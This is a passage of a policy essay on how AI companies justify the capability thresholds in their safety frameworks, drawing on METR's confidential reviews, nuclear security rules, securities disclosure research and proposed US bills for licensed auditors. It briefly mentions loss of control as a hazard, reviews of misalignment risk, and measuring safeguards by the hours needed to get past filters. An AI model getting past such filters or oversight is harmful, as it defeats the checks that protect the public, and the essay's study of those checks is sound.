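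Cotra's broader objection is that the science of how people might lose control of AI systems is too young for this division of labour. Her essay is subtitled "We can't develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgment". Her argument seems strongest for evidence whose meaning experts dispute. It is weaker for a list of pathogens, because the details would help researchers but might help attackers more.

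METR's reviews haven't covered that harder case. METR didn't review the February Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and the reviews it lists for the August report cover the sections on misalignment and automated research. Anthropic says it is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, but hasn't said whether SecureBio will examine the reasons for its weapons thresholds. The best public example of confidential review therefore concerns secrets that mostly interest rival companies, not secrets that would help someone make a weapon.

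### The risk of a leak

Reviewers can also leak information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed, but they failed. METR believes neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

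METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most restricted information kept to a small group inside the organisation. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and each additional reviewer adds a little more. Still, a company that shares an unredacted report with 200 of its own employees can hardly argue that sharing it with a team of six outsiders is too dangerous.

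### The attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop

The closest precedent comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, requires every plant to have guards who can stop the attackers described in an official "design basis threat". A public regulation outlines this threat. The attackers are well trained and willing to die, and they may come in several groups, with an insider's help, automatic weapons and vehicle bombs. The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are in protected documents that only people with a need to know can see.

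After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC revised the threat, and in April 2003 it required plants to prepare for more attackers, a longer list of weapons and larger vehicle bombs. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the NRC's process for revising the threat generally logical and well defined. Trained staff had studied what terrorists had shown they could do and recommended changes on that basis.

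But the same staff also collected comments from the nuclear industry, which would have to pay for the extra security. The industry objected to some proposals, including certain weapons, and the staff then changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. The GAO concluded that the process made it appear that the NRC had based changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, instead of on the threat, though it did not find that the industry had dictated the result. It also found that the commissioners, who made the final decision, had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop.

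The GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, to insulate the staff who assess the threat. It also recommended that the NRC develop explicit criteria for the commissioners' decisions.

The GAO published all this without revealing how many attackers a plant must prepare for. The weaknesses it found were in the process, and knowing about them wouldn't help an attacker. But outsiders couldn't have spotted them, because the NRC kept secret the recommendations that the staff had changed. The same problem is more serious at an AI company, because the company assesses the threat, makes the final decision and pays for the safeguards.

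The comparison also suggests that AI companies could be more open than the NRC. The NRC's number is dangerous to publish because someone who knew how many attackers a plant could stop would bring more. Knowing that OpenAI acts when a model can help novices doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The nearest equivalent of the NRC's number is the strength of a company's safeguards, measured, for example, by the hours it takes to get past its filters.

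The NRC also publicly explained why it refused to require protection against attacks with airliners. Critics had asked for this when the NRC sought comments on the outline before adopting a new version in 2007. The NRC refused mainly because it considered defence against aircraft a job for the military and other federal agencies. Because this reason was public, opponents could dispute it when they challenged the decision in court, though they lost in 2009.

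## Should developers have to publish their reasons, and who should judge them?

Critics of the airliner decision could dispute its reasoning because American law requires federal agencies to explain their rules. No such law covers an AI company's choice of its first capability threshold. California apparently asks for reasons only when a company changes a threshold. Europe asks companies to give their reasons to a regulator, but those reasons need not be made public.

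### What a duty would achieve

A company collects the revenue from a model just below its threshold, while other people bear most of the risk that the threshold is too high. The fear of lawsuits only partly corrects this, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and OpenAI doesn't count economic damage as severe until it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The people who bear the risk have no say in the threshold, so it seems reasonable for them to expect an explanation.

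Publication would also let people with relevant knowledge find weak assumptions in a rationale, as toxicologists could with the ammonia limits. Developers could learn from each other, too. At the moment, a company can copy a rival's wording without knowing the reasoning behind it. If OpenAI published its estimate of what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, a company that compares its models with current tools could adopt the same baseline or explain what was wrong with it. A voluntary system discourages such sharing, because the company that pays for the research may get nothing in return.

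In the United States, the main argument for disclosure is called "trust but verify". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set it out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had asked for advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier safety bill. They proposed that companies publish information about their systems, following clear standards from policymakers, and that independent evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports provide a check on what the companies say. They didn't endorse any particular law.

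In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report from November 2026, Singer and colleagues trace SB 53 to this idea. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 should ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it lets government bodies verify their claims.

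If that is the law's purpose, a framework that lists thresholds without reasons defeats it, even if the framework is legal, because an official who wants to verify the choice can examine only the wording. Singer and colleagues say the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. Since the aim is to produce evidence, it is probably best to demand detail about the reasons for a threshold rather than the test procedures, which go out of date faster.

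### Is there enough evidence for honest reasons?

Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will matter. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of its policy but speaks here for himself, gives an example. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this uncertain position. A company in that position might have no honest reason for choosing one threshold over another, and a legal duty to publish its reasons could push it to invent one.

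But Karnofsky's account is itself a reason, and a more informative one than most frameworks contain. Anthropic could write that its threshold marks the point where it can no longer rule out the harm, not the point where it thinks the harm becomes likely. Readers would then know that crossing the threshold is weak evidence of danger, and could ask how much earlier the doubts began.

A duty to publish reasons also doesn't have to require numbers. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence because, they say, AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. A company could call its choice a judgement, say who made it, and give the range of views. Anthropic did something similar for its policy proposals in June 2026, when it called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" and said it was more confident about some parts of its proposals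 than others (Anthropic, 2026). It could add a similar note to each of its thresholds.

### Do published reasons harden into promises?

Karnofsky also argues that after Anthropic published its original policy, people came to treat it as sacred, so any loosening looked dishonourable. He thinks this climate makes people afraid to admit mistakes and slow to fix things that don't work.

Karnofsky also thinks rigid commitments can do damage. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models against theft by governments once the models reached certain abilities, which its leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He says the goal was so daunting that it didn't motivate people as the earlier, achievable one had, and that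 it put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may also follow its wording and forget its purpose.

Most of this, though, concerns commitments such as "We will stop unless our security is this good", which restrict what a company can do. Publishing a reason, such as "we chose science graduates because of this study", only gives critics something to quote if the study turns out to be wrong. A rationale that lists the conditions for revision should make a later change easier to defend, since the company can point to the finding that triggered it.

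Karnofsky is right that candour can hurt a company. METR's calculation of a speed-up of 1.97 caused Anthropic more trouble than a vague statement would have, and a company that publishes its doubts will attract press coverage that a silent rival avoids. This is a reason to make publication compulsory, because no developer could then gain an advantage by staying silent.

Critics also have reason to be suspicious. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading AI companies have abandoned or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside rule stopped them. People who have watched this happen won't assume that the next revision is made in good faith, so a developer that wants their trust will need to show its reasoning.

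### Would lawyers write the reasons?

A company that is legally answerable for its framework has an incentive to put less in it. Under SB 53, a lawyer could reasonably advise replacing a detailed rationale with a sentence about threat modelling and expert input. Even without fear of liability, mandatory explanations tend to turn into standard text.

American company filings are a good test of these worries, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most public companies to describe their main risks in annual reports since 2005. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Of the 150 topics they sorted the text into, three, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all of the growth. Over the same period, the reports also became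 more repetitive and less specific, and contained more boilerplate.

Other studies give more support to a duty to explain, because they found useful information in the same kind of text. Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that the type of risk they wrote about most matched the type they faced. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared each company's filings with its earlier ones between 1995 and 2014. Buying shares in companies that kept their wording the same, and betting against those that changed it most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict. The changes contained bad news that most investors hadn't noticed.

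In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied how legal risk affects disclosure. Before the 2005 requirement, companies more likely to be sued disclosed more risks, updated the text more from year to year and used more readable language. After the requirement took effect, the other companies improved and the gap narrowed.

A likely reason is that the law rewarded disclosure. Since 1995, companies have had some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if they included "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have often rejected generic warnings. SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith but gives no extra protection for being specific. A legislature that wanted better rationales could add that protection, for instance by exempting a company from penalties for an honest mistake if its rationale included the evidence and the alternatives it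 rejected.

Investors can lose money by misreading a company filing, and they can sue, so many people have a reason to read filings closely. Even so, investors apparently missed the changes to filings that *Lazy Prices* studied. Hardly anyone stands to lose money over whether Google DeepMind's weapons threshold should start at "low to medium resourced actors", so supporters of a duty to publish reasons should worry that those reasons would get even less scrutiny.

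The studies also suggest how to word the disclosure requirement. Companies fill pages when a rule requires them to discuss a subject in general, so a rule for thresholds should require answers to specific questions, such as which other baseline years the company considered and why it rejected them. It should also make changes easy to see, because changes were the most valuable information in the filings. In 2020 the SEC told companies to move generic risks to the end of the risk factors section, under a separate heading, and a regulator could treat stock phrases about expert consultation the same way.

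### Three possible judges

The public and the raters are the right judges of how much risk to accept, because a virologist's opinion on how many deaths are tolerable shouldn't count for more than anyone else's. But they are poorly placed to check the facts in a rationale. Brundage et al. (2026), a paper on auditing, found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Ratings have also had little visible effect on what companies write.

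**Confidential expert reviewers** can see the hazardous parts of a threat model, but the company often chooses them. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make this kind of review compulsory by having licensed outside bodies assess whether a developer's framework is adequate for achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk. A threshold set too high would presumably make a framework inadequate, so these reviewers would have to examine the reasons for the thresholds, which reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports don't have to do.

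*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that "large" developers would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit. These are developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. "Very large" developers, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. Only about five companies would qualify.

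Finding the verifiers may be harder than passing the bill. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed each provision and found that the evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors the blueprint relied on didn't exist yet. The need is now urgent because a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

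The pool of people who could do the work is also small, and they move between policy research, government and AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the California report and contributed to Carnegie's, and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of Carnegie's advisers, is now at OpenAI, and another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The Carnegie report discloses all three moves, and nothing suggests that they affected the work. But a licensing body that excluded everyone with past or likely future ties to a developer might have few experts left.

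In a letter dated 16 September 2026 and published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the leaders of the US Senate for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. A month earlier, ARI's own blueprint (ARI, 2026) had proposed that companies continue writing their frameworks, subject to federal minimum standards.

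Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported that Anthropic had asked for government authority over risky models. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's rules and put the need to define harms and acceptable risks first. A month earlier, the government's AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wanted to help develop best practice and was not seeking to impose requirements.

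| Judge | What it can see | Who chooses it | What it can do about a poor reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and raters | Whatever the company publishes | Nobody | Criticise it, or give a low grade |
| Reviewers a company invites | Most of the private evidence | Usually the company | Publish a disagreement, if the contract allows |
| Licensed verifiers | The evidence needed to assess the framework | The company, from a licensed list | Find the framework inadequate |
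| A government agency | Whatever the law entitles it to | Elected officials | Reject the threshold or set its own |

### If the state sets the levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal that lists no sponsor, would take the choice away from developers. It seems to be separate from the six principles for AI legislation that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, outlined in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

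*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the federal standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI. Each level would have its own safeguards, just as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners with full access to models would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The proposal would also make companies civilly liable for knowingly concealing serious risks, in a part that mostly concerns military AI.

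The drafters promise to publish the levels but don't mention publishing the reasons for them or asking for comments. This matters because governments, like companies, can leave their choices unexplained. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August the administration had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models without releasing it. ARI's blueprint claims that the administration regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria".

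American law has a remedy for unexplained rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it in writing, and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. People harmed by the rule can challenge it, and a court must strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case on what counts as a good enough reason is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. In 1977, the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which work without any action by the passenger. It expected them to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981, carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly a type that people could easily detach.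 The department's safety agency concluded that the rule might do little good and scrapped it, and the insurer State Farm sued.

All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had never considered requiring airbags, an obvious alternative. Five of them also thought that it had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. A belt that stays connected until someone detaches it might get more use than one that people have to fasten on every trip.

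The Court didn't order anyone to install airbags, and the agency could still have dropped the rule if it had found better reasons. Instead, the department brought the requirement back in 1984. It was to be phased in starting with the 1987 models unless enough states passed seat belt laws, and not enough did.

This standard would expose many of the gaps in today's AI thresholds. An agency that adopted OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks would have to explain why the model must threaten "many" well-defended systems rather than just one. If it used 2021 as a baseline and commenters proposed 2023, it would have to answer them. The Court also said that an agency may act under uncertainty but can't just "recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" as its justification. A court would check only whether the agency had considered the important points and connected its evidence to its choice,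 not whether the threshold was the best one.

However, the procedure is slow. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the 16 significant rules it reviewed had taken about four years on average. Four years ago, no AI company had a safety framework. The Act lets agencies skip public comment when they have good cause or when a rule involves a military function, and the November proposal's six-month deadline and focus on national security would tempt agencies to use both exemptions. Agencies that did so would publish a threshold faster, but with less explanation than the coalition probably intends.

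The bills before Congress would create something in between. Hashim and colleagues describe three, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, senators were also discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer would find it hard to prove this without explaining why it had set its thresholds where it did.

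OpenAI also wants companies to act together. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, called for "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures to help safety keep pace with capabilities, and promised concrete proposals on pacing soon. A shared limit would answer Anthropic's complaint that a careful developer gains little by stopping alone. But if a few companies negotiated the limit in private, outsiders would have even less to judge it by than they do now, because they could no longer ask why companies' limits differ.

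### Where the disagreement lies

Some of these positions are hard to reconcile. People who think the evidence is too thin for a company to explain its threshold can't easily support thresholds set by the state, since an agency would rely on the same trials and many of the same experts. Anyone who thinks federal agencies could produce sound hazard levels in six months must believe either that the evidence is good enough or that a rough standard is better than companies' own standards. The second belief is easier to defend, and the same reasoning would support publishing a rough rationale.

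METR's record offers evidence for both sides of the debate over whether reviewers can be independent. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" claim even though Anthropic had invited it in. This suggests that a reviewer can depend on a company for access and still contradict it. But in one round, METR had to accept a veto over publication. Licensing would make a reviewer answer to a licensing body as well as to the company that hires it, but wouldn't do much about the small number of qualified people.

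The least settled question is whether publishing reasons changes what anyone does. The airbag case is good evidence that it can, at least when a court can send a decision back, but SaferAI's low scores barely changed the behavior of the companies that received them. Karnofsky offers some evidence from inside Anthropic. He believes that its written policy made the company much better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with weapons, because it gave many separate teams a common goal. But that goal came from the commitment, and the teams would have had it even if Anthropic had never explained why the threshold was there.
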